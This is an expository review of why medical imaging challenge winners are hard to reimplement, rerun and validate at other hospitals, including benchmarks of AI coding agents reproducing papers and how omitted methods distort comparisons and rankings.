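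The project had asked the original teams to rewrite their own entries at a hackathon, and EMC-EB was the main organiser's entry. These teams could consult the original code for any missing details. Someone with only a written description would have to guess at them, which would probably lead to larger discrepancies.

Rewriting the algorithms proved difficult. The project collected eight, but only three arrived by the hackathon's deadline. Some contained bugs, some worked with only one dataset, and one had no separate functions for training and prediction. Two were written mainly in R and had to be called from Python. After much repair work, Mulder could retrain and retest only three of the eight, including the two benchmarks.

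Bron wrote that the project aimed for usable, readable code with scores close enough to the original, rather than exactly the same performance. This is reasonable for a shared library, but a difference of 0.040 is too large for comparing methods. Anyone who uses the rewritten support vector machine as a baseline should call it a new version.

### A retinopathy model without its code

An older replication attempt, made outside a challenge, also used different data. In 2016, Google researchers published a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. They reported an AUC of 0.99 on two test sets but did not publish the source code. Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2018), in *Replication study*, chose to replicate it partly because the paper described its method in more detail than similar papers did. Their version reached an AUC of 0.94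 on public images from the same screening programme and 0.80 on Messidor-2, a public test set also used in the original study.

The paper did not say how the original team had normalised the images, that is, how it had scaled the pixel values before training. Voets and colleagues therefore tried three common ways:

| Normalisation | AUC, screening images | AUC, Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale to between −1 and 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
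| Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Scale to between 0 and 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

One unstated choice was thus associated with a difference of up to 0.08. The paper also did not specify exactly when to stop training. The original team stopped when the AUC on the validation set peaked, but AUC fluctuates during training, so a program needs a rule for how long to wait before it treats a value as the peak. Voets and colleagues settled on ten epochs after trying several settings. The optimiser was also uncertain, because the original paper named stochastic gradient descent, while a list of settings published later named RMSProp, a related algorithm.

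In 2018 Voets and colleagues blamed their failure on insufficient detail in the method description. They were more cautious in the journal version, *Reproduction study using public data* (Voets, Møllersen and Bongo, 2019). By then their AUCs were 0.951 and 0.853, still well below 0.99, and they considered the data the more likely cause. They had trained on 57,146 images with a single grade each, whereas the original team had 118,419 images graded by several ophthalmologists. Their Messidor-2 grades applied to whole patients, and the original team's to single images. The original team told them privately that training on images from only one source could alone change the AUC by 10%.

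Voets and colleagues list four possible explanations: different data, better-tuned settings in the original, an error in the original study, and an error in their own. They could not tell which applied. They did not think their result refuted the original finding, since other groups had also detected retinopathy with deep learning. A challenge removes much of the uncertainty about data because the organisers give everyone the same training cases and reference answers, so ROBUST-MIS is the better test of a written description.

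### When a description is enough

Some methods can be rebuilt well from their written descriptions. In 2019 a study group of the International Society for Magnetic Resonance in Medicine gave participants about five weeks to rebuild CG-SENSE, a classic method for reconstructing MRI images, from the original paper alone. Maier, Baete and colleagues (2020) report in *CG-SENSE revisited* that the resulting images looked nearly the same.

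CG-SENSE has no trained weights. It solves a system of linear equations to find the image that best explains the signals measured by the scanner's receiver coils. Two correct programs that start from the same equations should produce almost the same image, even if they share no code. A neural network has no single correct set of weights, so its result depends on the whole training procedure. The organisers had also picked a paper that they expected participants to reproduce.

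Even so, the participants' programs differed in details, including density compensation, which corrects for the scanner sampling some parts of the signal more densely than others, and regularisation, an extra term that stabilises the solution. They also assumed different image orientations, fields of view and resolutions. Maier and colleagues recommend publishing code and data even for a method of this kind.

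The details that caused or may have caused trouble in these four cases were:

| Part of the method | What the description left open | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Data split | Which cases the team used for training and which for validation | ROBUST-MIS |
| Image normalisation | The scaling of pixel values | Retinopathy model |
| Missing measurements | How the program fills them in | TADPOLE-SHARE (suspected, and a problem of rewriting) |
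| Data augmentation | Strength, probability, order, and what counts as an epoch | ROBUST-MIS |
| Stopping and model selection | How long to wait for a peak; which measure or person chose the final network | Retinopathy model, ROBUST-MIS |
| Inference | Thresholds, and the reasons for steps that follow the network | ROBUST-MIS |
| Image reconstruction | Density compensation, regularisation, orientation and field of view | CG-SENSE |

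Most of these details would take a line or two to write down. Teams may leave them out because they seem too minor to mention, or because the program used a default value that nobody consciously chose.

### AI agents as reimplementers

AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code on its own, could take over much of the work of reimplementation. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the most useful recent test, asked agents to reproduce one stated result from each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The best success rate was 41% for papers with released code, data and weights, 27% for papers with code but no weights, which required the agent to train the model, and 15% for papers without code.

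The gap between 41% and 15% probably overstates the effect of missing code, because each figure comes from a different set of papers. Papers released without code may also be harder in other ways, and the agents may have seen some of the released code in training. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), an earlier benchmark, is better designed to measure this effect because it takes papers with working code and hides varying amounts of it, so the same paper can be used at several levels of difficulty. Agents did noticeably better with several attempts than with one, but someone without the original code may not be able to tell which attempt is right.

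RECLAIM's rates also underestimate what agents can do in late 2026. Salunkhe and colleagues ran four models once per paper and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Many of the failures came from poor work that better agents might avoid. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Failed runs used on average only 29% of their available computing time. Successful agents that had to rebuild part of a method checked that part against a value in the paper before spending computing time on the full experiment. People rebuilding a method would benefit from doing the same.

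In another 76 runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but its result fell outside the permitted range. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions for comparison, so they could not tell whether the cause was a mistake by the agent or the random seed and hardware. Reinke and colleagues had the same difficulty with ROBUST-MIS.

Rebuilding a method from its paper is hard for human experts as well as AI agents. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that on PaperBench, an earlier benchmark in which agents rebuild papers from scratch, machine-learning experts scored 41% and the best agent of the time scored 27%. In materials science, *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) reports that the best agent succeeded in 53% of cases, and that working out an incompletely described procedure from the paper's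 text remained a major bottleneck.

Hans and Bilionis (2026) report more favourable results in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*. They gave a Codex agent special instructions for replicating papers and released its work on twelve case studies. They also gave it follow-up prompts after the initial one, so human guidance may have contributed to its success.

The largest effort was a 19-day event in 2026 in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check ICML papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that participants examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers, so a single reproduction attempt is weak evidence about a paper, whether it succeeds or fails.

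None of these studies tested medical challenge entries. *ReX-MLE* (2025) comes closest, with 20 tasks taken from medical imaging challenges. Most of the agents' submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human competitors. But the agents devised their own methods, so their ranking is weak evidence about whether they could follow someone else's description. Agents have also improved a great deal since then. Repeating the ROBUST-MIS experiment with current agents, and adding retraining with the original code, would be useful.

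Better agents will remove many of the failures in these studies, but they cannot recover choices that nobody wrote down. For example, "random rotation" could mean rotations of up to 10 degrees or up to 90 degrees. An agent can guess what most people would do, as Reinke and colleagues did, and the guess will often be good. It will tend to be wrong where the team did something unusual, which may be why the team won.

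An agent can also try many settings and see which one reproduces the published score. If a description leaves ten choices open, with three plausible options for each, there are 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. Training a final model took a median of 24 hours of GPU time in the survey by Eisenmann and colleagues, so trying them all would take about 1.4 million GPU hours. Varying one choice at a time needs only 21 training runs, or about 500 GPU hours, which is feasible but can miss choices that work only in combination.

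Either way, the search can at best find settings that give the same score, which does not guarantee the same predictions for individual patients. The test answers in a challenge are also hidden, so the agent may have few or no chances to compare its version with the original.

Agents could, however, make it cheap to measure how much a description leaves open. The average run in RECLAIM cost about $12, though rebuilding a large medical imaging model would cost more. A researcher could have ten agents rebuild a winner independently and compare the scores, then train one version repeatedly to see how much scores vary by chance. If the scores of the ten versions varied much more than that, it would be a reason not to use any single version as the baseline. The researcher would still have to ask the team what it actually did, as Voets and colleagues did when they wrote to the developers of the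 retinopathy model.

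## Running released winners again, on old and new patients

When a team releases its code, other researchers don't have to guess how to reimplement the method, but they still have to get the program running on a different computer, where it may give different results. If it reproduces its original score, they can test it on patients from other hospitals. Most challenge winners tested on new patients have lost accuracy, although an ensemble built from the winners of a 2022 stroke challenge did not.

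### Ten lung cancer winners

The 2017 Data Science Bowl, a contest on Kaggle, asked teams to predict from a chest CT scan whether a patient would develop lung cancer within a year. It offered $1 million in prizes, and 394 teams completed all its phases. The rules required prize winners to publish their code under an open-source licence. This allowed Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) to collect the code and documentation of all ten winning solutions from Kaggle's announcement of the results for their paper *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images*.

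Getting the code to run took more work because the teams had used six deep-learning libraries between them, often in customised versions that no longer worked with current releases. Yu and colleagues rebuilt each solution's software environment, reran the code, and packaged the solutions as Docker images with the versions and patches they needed. They put the images online so that other researchers would not have to repeat the work.

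The competition scored predictions by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily:

log-loss = −(1/n) × Σ [y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here n is the number of patients, y is 1 for a patient with cancer and 0 for one without, and p is the predicted probability of cancer. A lower log-loss is better. A patient with cancer adds 0.22 to the sum if the prediction was 0.8, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a log-loss of 0.69. In the training data, 26% of patients had cancer, and predicting 0.26 for everyone gives a log-loss of about 0.57 if the test patients have the same share.

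| Place | Team | Main software | Log-loss, final test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grt123 | PyTorch | 0.39975 |
| 2 | Julian de Wit and Daniel Hammack | Keras, TensorFlow, Theano | 0.40117 |
| 3 | Aidence | TensorFlow | 0.40127 |
| 4 | qfpxfd | Keras, TensorFlow, Caffe | 0.40183 |
| 5 | Therapixel | TensorFlow | 0.40409 |
| 6 | MDai | Keras, TensorFlow, XGBoost | 0.41629 |
| 7 | DL Munich | TensorFlow | 0.42751 |
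| 8 | Alex, Andre, Gilberto and Shize | Keras, Theano, XGBoost | 0.43019 |
| 9 | Deep Breath | Theano, Lasagne | 0.43872 |
| 10 | Owkin | Keras, TensorFlow, XGBoost | 0.44068 |

Yu and colleagues write that they reproduced the results, but the paper gives only this one final-test score for each solution and none from the rerun, so readers can't see how closely the two matched. The researchers also did not test the solutions on scans from outside the competition.

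Yu and colleagues compared the competition's two test sets. The public set, with 198 patients, gave teams feedback during the contest, and the final set, with 506, decided the ranking. Among the top ten teams, scores on the two sets were only moderately related (a Spearman rank correlation of 0.39, where 1 means the same order). Two of the ten did worse on the public set than they would have by predicting 0.5 for every patient. Yu and colleagues see this as a reason for concern about generalisation, but the evidence is weak because the public set was small and the final set had newer scans with thinner slices. One participant had also worked out how to extract the public set's answers from the five-digit leaderboard scores, and several others copied the method.

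*Health Care AI Limited by Reproducibility Challenges*, an AI Business article, reports a harsher result. The winning algorithms reached only 60 to 70% accuracy when Yu tried them again, and the article quotes Yu as saying that almost all of them "failed miserably". Both AI Business and a news feature excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society say that the scans were a subset of the competition's own data, so the result is not evidence of failure on new patients.

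The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Both articles contrast them with an accuracy above 90% at detecting lung nodules, but the competition scored predictions of cancer, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing. Predicting "no cancer" for everyone would have been right for 74% of the training patients. Judging a figure of 60 to 70% requires knowing how many patients in the subset had cancer and what probability counted as a positive prediction. A figure in that range could result from weak models, a badly chosen threshold or an error in the rerun.

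### How a rerun breaks

Some faults stop a program with an error message and waste the user's time. Faults that let the program finish but produce wrong numbers are more dangerous, because the user may blame the method.

Missing weights usually stop the program at once. But a team may upload weights from the wrong training run. If the network architecture is the same, the program will load them without an error and give slightly different predictions.

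Hard-coded paths are rarely more than a nuisance. The program stops because it looks for its scans or weights in a folder that exists only on the developer's computer, and it works once the user corrects the path.

Lost software versions can take much longer to sort out, as with the lung cancer solutions. Three of the ten relied on Theano, whose main developers announced in 2017 that they would stop work on it. A newer version of a library may not run old code, or may run it with a changed default, such as a different way of resizing images, that alters the network's input without warning.

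Preprocessing left out of the released package is probably the easiest fault to miss. Most of the lung cancer winners rescaled every scan to a fixed voxel size, which differed between teams. If a release omits that step and a user feeds in raw scans, the network will receive nodules at the wrong size but still return a probability. The organisers of ISLES'22, a 2022 challenge on outlining stroke lesions in MRI, reduced this risk by handing out raw scans, so every team had to build preprocessing into its entry. *DeepISLES* (de la Rosa, Reyes and colleagues, 2025) combined the three leading entries into a single public tool that accepts scans in the format hospitals export.

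PANDA, a 2020 challenge on grading prostate cancer in biopsy images, gives the best evidence on the effects of hardware and random seeds. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisers reran 15 of its leading algorithms. They collected each team's inference script, weights and auxiliary files, along with the exact Docker image the team had used on Kaggle. They then ran everything on both Google Cloud and a Finnish research cluster, making only small changes to install missing software.

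The algorithms performed the same on both systems, so hardware differences need not affect performance when the software environment is fixed. However, a container does not include a graphics processor, and a model will not run on a machine with too little memory. PANDA had avoided that problem by limiting all entries to 16 GB of graphics memory and six hours of processing.

Some PANDA algorithms gave different answers each time they ran, even with fixed weights. They randomly altered copies of each test image, without a fixed seed, and combined the predictions for those copies. Bulten and colleagues ran each of these algorithms five times and averaged the scores. For a hospital, fixing the seed would be more practical, since the same image should get the same grade on every run.

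### Failed reproduction and poor generalisation

A reproduction fails when a rerun doesn't reach the original score on the original test cases. The release may be incomplete, the user may have made a mistake, or the original score may have been wrong. Poor generalisation means a faithful copy of the method does worse on other patients. People often confuse the two because both produce a score below the one on the leaderboard.

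The PANDA organisers tested the algorithms on old and new patients separately. They first ran all 15 algorithms on the challenge's own hidden cases and checked the results against the leaderboard, which also confirmed that no team had quietly improved its algorithm after the deadline. They then ran the algorithms on biopsies from elsewhere.

Hu, Patel and Ball (2024) encountered both problems in *Assessing the Performance of Models from the 2022 RSNA Cervical Spine Fracture Detection Competition*. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran the competition, in which entries had to find neck fractures in CT scans, and eight entries won gold. Hu and colleagues wanted to test all eight at a trauma centre in Toronto. They first tried to reproduce the old scores on the competition's private test set. They could not reproduce the second-place entry's score, even though they had its source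 code and the team's technical posts, so they tested only the other seven on the new patients.

The article does not give the score Hu and colleagues obtained for the second-place entry, or a cause. The study does not show that this entry generalises badly, because nobody in the study had a working copy of it. If Hu and colleagues had skipped the first step, they might have reported a low score in Toronto and blamed the method.

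| Rerun on the old test cases | Score on new patients | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the old score | About the same | The method works as well at the new hospital |
| Matches the old score | Lower | The method generalises less well, or the new cases or their reference answers are harder |
| Misses the old score | Any | The copy is faulty or the old score was wrong; the new score is not evidence about the winner |
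| Not attempted | Lower | Either explanation is possible |

Outsiders often end up in the last row because they don't have the hidden test cases. A team can help by releasing a few sample scans with the exact output its program should give. Comparing outputs on these scans would catch most silent faults, although it would not verify the leaderboard score.

### What happens at other hospitals

Four studies report scores for challenge entries on both the challenge's own test cases and new patients. Three cover PANDA, the neck fracture challenge and ISLES'22. The fourth covers the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, which asked for the probability that a woman would receive a breast cancer diagnosis within 12 months. In *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation*, Hsu, Hippe and colleagues (2022) ran the challenge's 11 best models at the University of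 California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

| Challenge | Algorithms | New data | Measure | Challenge score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA | 15 | 741 American biopsies | Mean weighted kappa | 0.931 | 0.862 |
| PANDA | 15 | 330 Swedish biopsies | Mean weighted kappa | 0.931 | 0.868 |
| RSNA neck fractures | 7 | 1,308 CT series without contrast agent, Toronto | Mean AUC | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| RSNA neck fractures | 7 | 521 CT series with contrast agent, Toronto | Mean AUC | 0.96 | 0.88 |
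| DREAM mammography | 11, combined | 37,317 examinations, UCLA | AUC | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| ISLES'22 | 3, combined | 1,685 MRI scans, Johns Hopkins | Median Dice | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Weighted kappa measures how well two sets of grades agree. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Disagreements lower it more when the two grades are further apart.

Winners' scores should fall somewhat on new patients even at the same hospital, because organisers pick winners by their test scores and so tend to pick entries that were a little lucky on those cases. The PANDA organisers also used test scores to choose their 15 algorithms. But most of the falls in the table are probably too large for luck to explain.

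**Prostate biopsies.** The PANDA algorithms still found nearly all the cancers at the new sites, but they raised more false alarms. Bulten and colleagues give the example of the algorithm with the median balanced accuracy. It cleared 92.9% of the benign biopsies among the challenge's own cases, but 75.2% in the American set, where it reported cancer in 63 of 254 benign biopsies. Different grading habits are an unlikely cause, because European and American specialists agreed closely when they graded each other's cases.

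Bulten and colleagues think the cut-offs between grades were partly to blame. The teams had set them on European images, and other laboratories prepare and scan tissue differently. A hospital could adjust the cut-offs on a sample of its own biopsies, which is much easier than retraining the algorithms. Even without that adjustment, on a subset of 237 biopsies, the algorithms agreed with the specialists about as well as American general pathologists did, with a kappa of 0.828 for the algorithms and 0.820 for the pathologists.

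The Toronto averages for neck fractures hide large differences between models that had looked almost equal in the competition. On scans without contrast agent, the AUC of the entry called QWER fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and Speedrun's fell from 0.95 to 0.79, although the two had been only 0.01 apart on the leaderboard. These scans included only 55 fracture cases, so the estimates are rough, but the two models' confidence intervals do not overlap.

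Contrast agent caused a separate problem. The competition had excluded contrast-enhanced scans, in which small bright vessels can look like fragments of bone. One model, Skecherz, detected all 75 fractures on such scans but also wrongly flagged a fracture on 373 of the 446 scans that had none. The models were not built for these scans, but the result is relevant to hospitals because trauma centres often give contrast agent.

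The choice of measure can hide the decline. On scans without contrast agent, the seven models' average accuracy rose from 91.0% in the competition to 91.8% in Toronto, but their sensitivity, the share of fractures they detected, fell from 87.2% to 67.0%. Accuracy stayed high because only 4.2% of the Toronto scans showed a fracture, compared with 46% in the competition, so a model could miss a third of the fractures with little effect on its accuracy.

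The Toronto hospital had also contributed other patients' scans to the competition, so it was not entirely new to the models. According to *SpineMAE*, a paper on a different fracture model, one leading entry's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85 when it was tested on an external dataset. The entry's sensitivity hardly changed, but its specificity, the share of fracture-free patients it cleared, dropped from 94% to 70%.

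**Mammography.** The DREAM ensemble's AUC was 0.92 in an earlier external test on Swedish women, but fell to 0.85 at UCLA, where the single models scored 0.77 to 0.83. With the threshold set to match the radiologists' false-alarm rate, the ensemble found 55% of the cancers, while the radiologists found 83%. All three groups of women had been examined on similar equipment, so equipment differences do not obviously explain the drop. The earlier two groups were mostly white, while about 40% of the UCLA examinations with recorded ethnicity were of women from other groups. When Hsu and colleagues added the radiologist's assessment to the ensemble, the combination did particularly badly in Hispanic women and in women who had already had breast cancer.

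Hsu and colleagues measured the size of the fall by comparing the UCLA result with the published scores, which assumes that the models ran at UCLA as they had in the challenge. That is likely, since the team did not modify them. The team also had to exclude examinations that lacked the standard images or the clinical data the models needed, so the ensemble may do worse, or not run at all, where records are less complete.

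**Stroke.** The ISLES'22 result is the most encouraging of the four. The Johns Hopkins scans came from 11 scanners over ten years, and the ensemble's Dice scores on them did not differ significantly from those in the challenge. On 417 of the scans, the ensemble also beat a model that other researchers had trained on Johns Hopkins data. De la Rosa and colleagues believe the challenge's raw, varied scans helped, but they had no comparison group to test this.

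Combining the entries improved the worst results more than the typical ones. The three algorithms had median Dice scores of 0.79, 0.81 and 0.82 on their own, close to the ensemble's 0.82. But the algorithm SWAN scored 0.10 or less on its worst 5% of scans, while the ensemble scored 0.45 or less on its worst 5%. Medians don't show these failures, which matter a good deal to a doctor who relies on the outline.

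In the largest recent test, described in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) sent 41 algorithms for outlining brain tumours to 32 institutions, 24 of which had supplied no training data. Thirty-six of the algorithms were entries to BraTS 2021, an earlier challenge with the same training images. The hospitals kept the scans and returned only the results. The algorithms did well on average, but their performance dropped at some institutions, and even the top-ranked one failed completely on some patients. Zenk and colleagues conclude that such algorithms may need adapting to each hospital before wide use. The result of a single external test, good or bad, is therefore a poor predictor of how an algorithm will perform at another hospital.

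New images of the same patients make a cleaner comparison, because the disease and the reference answers stay the same. *CheXpedition* (Rajpurkar, 2020) reran ten entries to the CheXpert chest X-ray challenge on photographs of the original X-rays. Their average AUC was 0.916, compared with 0.924 on the originals. *CheXphotogenic* (2020) reports a loss of 0.016 for eight entries. Photographing the X-rays evidently reduced performance only slightly. *CheXternal* (2021) found that none of the same eight entries did significantly worse than radiologists on 420 X-rays from another institution.

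### Entries that escape the test

These studies could include only entries that someone could run. *CheXphotogenic* describes its eight models as the best "available" ones among the 94 on the leaderboard, so any higher-ranked entry that was unavailable went untested. The second phase of PANDA was voluntary, and two of the ten highest-ranked teams did not take part. The second-place neck fracture entry has no score on the Toronto patients.

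This puts open teams at a disadvantage. Seven neck fracture teams released working code, so there are now published results showing how much worse their models did on ordinary hospital patients. A competitor with a closed model could keep quoting 0.96 and would look better to a reader comparing published scores, though the only difference might be that nobody had tested the closed model on such patients.

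A closed winner would probably lose accuracy at a new hospital too, but subtracting a typical loss would not reliably correct its score. On the Toronto scans without contrast agent, the seven models lost between 0.04 and 0.16 of AUC, and their competition scores did not predict which would lose most. It is better to treat a closed winner's performance on other patients as unknown.

Researchers can test whether a model generalises without public source code, as long as they have a sealed program that runs. *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud* explains that the DREAM organisers had running copies because teams could not be given the mammograms and had to submit containers instead. Hsu and colleagues later used the models as black boxes. An owner who wants to keep even the container private could offer access through an online interface. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial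 intelligence with MedPerf*, which describes the platform behind the 32-institution brain tumour test, reports initial experiments towards this.

Organisers could therefore ask companies to allow such tests without asking them to publish anything, though a drop in the score would be hard to explain without the code.

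## How leaving out a method changes a comparison

A new method can come first in a comparison because a better one is missing. If researchers leave out the best existing method, the new method's lead grows by the gap between the omitted method and the best one they kept. Under some ranking rules, leaving out a weak method can also change which of the others wins.

### Exclusion by organisers and by later researchers

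Organisers leave out entries that don't run or don't meet the rules. In SMILE-UHURA, a 2023 challenge on outlining small brain vessels in MRI scans, the organisers asked for containers and disqualified any that crashed or ran out of memory on their computer. According to *SMILE-UHURA Challenge*, 13 methods had produced results by the day of the event. Three more worked after troubleshooting, and the organisers added them to the paper. The ranking announced at the event and the published comparison therefore cover different sets of methods.

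Other organisers require a written report. In VIPriors, a series of computer-vision challenges outside medicine, a public platform ranked every submission automatically, but the official rankings included only entries with a technical report. Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* that the organisers needed the reports to check the entries and analyse their methods. A team that scored well but submitted no report would appear in the platform's ranking but not in the official one.

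Later researchers usually leave out a method because they cannot run it, and a challenge's rules affect how often this happens. The organisers of KiTS19, a challenge on kidney tumours in CT scans, encouraged teams to release their code but did not require it. *The state of the art in kidney and kidney tumor segmentation* (2019) explains that they wanted to find the best methods and feared that a requirement would put teams off. The challenge attracted 100 teams, but relatively few of their submissions were open source. The organisers also did not collect the teams' programs, so they had none to pass on to later researchers.

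When organisers exclude an entry that never ran, it has no score, so nobody can tell how it would have affected the ranking. If a later researcher leaves out a ranked entry, readers can still find its score on the leaderboard, but they first have to notice that it is missing. No researchers seem to have stated outright in a benchmark paper that they left out a challenge winner for lack of code. That doesn't show the practice is rare, because papers normally contain no mention of omitted methods. Hu and colleagues set a nearly ideal example of openness by naming the neck fracture entry they left out and giving the reason.

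### How a missing leader inflates the gain

Researchers who introduce a method normally report its lead over the best method in their table:

claimed gain = new score − best included score

The real gain is the new score minus the best score of any existing method. Subtracting the real gain from the claimed one gives the inflation:

inflation = best score overall − best included score

The new method's score cancels out, so the inflation doesn't depend on how good the new method is. The inflation is zero if the researchers included the best existing method. If they left it out, any new method that scores between the best included method and the best existing one will look like the best when it isn't. The formula assumes that higher scores are better and that all scores come from the same test cases.

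SMILE-UHURA is a useful example because its organisers published scores for all 16 submitted methods, along with links to code. Eight of the methods list a source repository. The organisers tested each method on two sets of scans, an "open" set from the same study as the training data and a "secret" set from another study. The correct answers to both are hidden. Each method's score is its median Dice over the people in the set.

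| | Open test set | Secret test set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 7 |
| Best score, all 16 methods | 0.838 | 0.716 |
| Best score, the eight with source code | 0.837 | 0.716 |
| Best score, the eight without LSGroup | 0.803 | 0.708 |
| Better of the organisers' two baselines | 0.808 | 0.692 |
| Median score, all 16 methods | 0.804 | 0.689 |
| Median score, the eight with source code | 0.761 | 0.676 |

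The leader on the open test set, ADAR_LAB TriUNet, has no public source code. The runner-up, LSGroup, does, and it scored almost the same. A researcher who compared a new method with only the eight methods that have source code would therefore overstate its gain over the best one by only 0.001. The median score would drop much further, from 0.804 to 0.761, so a new method with a Dice score of 0.78 would appear to be above the median when it was below the median for all methods.

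If LSGroup had not published its code either, the best remaining submission would score 0.803, below the organisers' DS6 baseline at 0.808. A new method scoring 0.815 would then beat everything in the researcher's table, with a claimed gain of 0.007, but it would actually trail TriUNet by 0.023 and place eighth. The comparison would overstate the gain by 0.030 (0.838 − 0.808), three times the typical improvement claimed in the segmentation papers that Christodoulou and colleagues examined.

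LSGroup, which has source code, scored highest on the secret set, so keeping only methods with source code causes no inflation. Without LSGroup, the best remaining score would be 0.708 and the inflation 0.008. A new method scoring 0.712 would then appear to lead by 0.004, although it would trail LSGroup by 0.004.

One team's decision to publish therefore accounted for most of the difference on both test sets. A good public baseline from the organisers also limits the inflation. On the open set, the baseline reduced the hypothetical inflation from 0.035 to 0.030, but on the secret set it was too weak to help.

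These figures are imprecise estimates of quality. The open test set has four people, so a gap of 0.023 could easily be due to chance, and TriUNet came only fourth on the secret set. The highest of 16 scores also tends to benefit from luck, so the real gap to the leader is probably smaller than the formula gives. The same uncertainty applies to the new method's claimed lead of 0.007.

The eight methods without source code had a median Dice of 0.827 on the open set, compared with 0.761 for the other eight. On the secret set the medians were 0.689 and 0.676. This example shows that methods with public code can be an unrepresentative sample of a leaderboard. It doesn't show that teams with better methods hide their code, because the 16 methods came from only eight teams, and four of the methods without code came from a single team.

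The comparison also depends on the rule for excluding methods. Fifteen of the 16 methods have a public container, and the other has source code, so a researcher who required a working program instead of source code could in principle test all of them. Missing source code is a poor reason to leave a method with a container out of a comparison on new scans of the same type.

A link to source code also doesn't guarantee that the code is what the team entered. Three of the eight SMILE-UHURA methods with a repository came from the team Koala, and their link leads to VesselBoost, a toolbox the team developed later. *SMILE-UHURA Challenge* warns against treating the two as equivalent. Anyone who ran VesselBoost and labelled the result "Koala" would be testing a different method from the ones Koala entered.

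Larger test sets would not solve the problem of missing methods. Christodoulou and colleagues found that more than 80% of the 347 papers they sampled claimed to outperform existing methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported this with a significance test. They estimated that the claim had a more than 30% chance of being false in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. False here means that the top-ranked method in a paper's own table is no better than the second. The estimates do not account for a better method missing from the table, so state-of-the-art claims are probably wrong more often than these figures suggest.

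### How a missing weak method can change the winner

Removing one method can change the order of the others if organisers rank the methods separately for each patient and then average the ranks. This never happens if they average each method's scores over all patients and then rank the averages.

Suppose three methods compete on five patients. On three patients the order is B, A, C, and on the other two it is A, C, B.

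| Method | Ranks on the five patients | Mean rank | Ranks without C | Mean rank without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 | – | – |

Leaving out C changes the winner from A to B. C never beats A, but it pushes B down to third place on two patients. Either result is defensible, since B does better than A on most patients and A is never last. But the choice between them shouldn't depend on whether C's team released its code.

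This exact situation is uncommon in imaging challenges. *Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of the 2018 ranking analysis, found that 70% of rankings based on a single measure averaged the scores first and only 1% ranked the methods on each case first. But organisers who rank methods on several measures and average those ranks can get the same reversal.

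Rankings that count significant wins, as the accuracy ranking in ROBUST-MIS did, also depend on which methods are included. Suppose A and B do not differ significantly, both beat C, and only A beats D. A has two wins and B has one. If D is left out, A and B tie, and if a method that only B beats is then added, B ranks above A.

The significance of a difference between two methods can itself depend on the other methods. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, demonstrate this for a common test that compares the mean ranks of two methods, R_A and R_B:

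z = |R_A − R_B| / √(m(m + 1) / (6n))

Here m is the number of methods and n the number of datasets, and a large z counts as a significant difference. In one of their examples, A has an accuracy of 50% on ten datasets and 80% on ten others, while B has 80% on the first ten and 50% on the others. When only A and B are compared, they are equal. Adding three more methods changes their mean ranks to 2 and 3.5, and the difference between them is then significant under the test.

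This can favour a new method if its developers also enter weaker versions of it, as they often do to show what each component contributes. Suppose a new method and an older rival each come first on 10 of 20 datasets. When the rival wins, the new method comes second. When the new method wins, its three weaker versions take the next three places and the rival comes fifth. The new method's mean rank is then 1.5 and the rival's is 3, a significant difference by this test, even though each beat the other equally often. In a table with few outside methods, most of the entries may be weaker versions of the new one.

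Additional methods can also hide a real difference. In another of their examples, the chance of detecting that B was better than A was 94% when the test included only those two methods. It fell to about 5% when the test also included three much stronger methods.

Benavoli and colleagues found the same dependence with seven real classifiers on 54 datasets. They compared two of the classifiers within each of the ten possible groups of four that included both, and the difference was significant in seven of the groups. They recommend a test that uses only the scores of the two methods being compared, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gave a p-value of 0.0002 for this pair regardless of which other classifiers were in the group.

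Even that remedy does not remove the effect entirely, because researchers who make many comparisons have to correct their p-values for the number of comparisons. The SMILE-UHURA organisers used the Wilcoxon test to compare each of the 16 methods with their DS6 baseline on all 11 people from both test sets. If a method scores higher on every person, the p-value is 2/2^11, or about 0.001. Their correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 16, the number of comparisons, giving 0.016. They report this value for LSGroup's Dice score, so LSGroup must have beaten the baseline on all 11 people.

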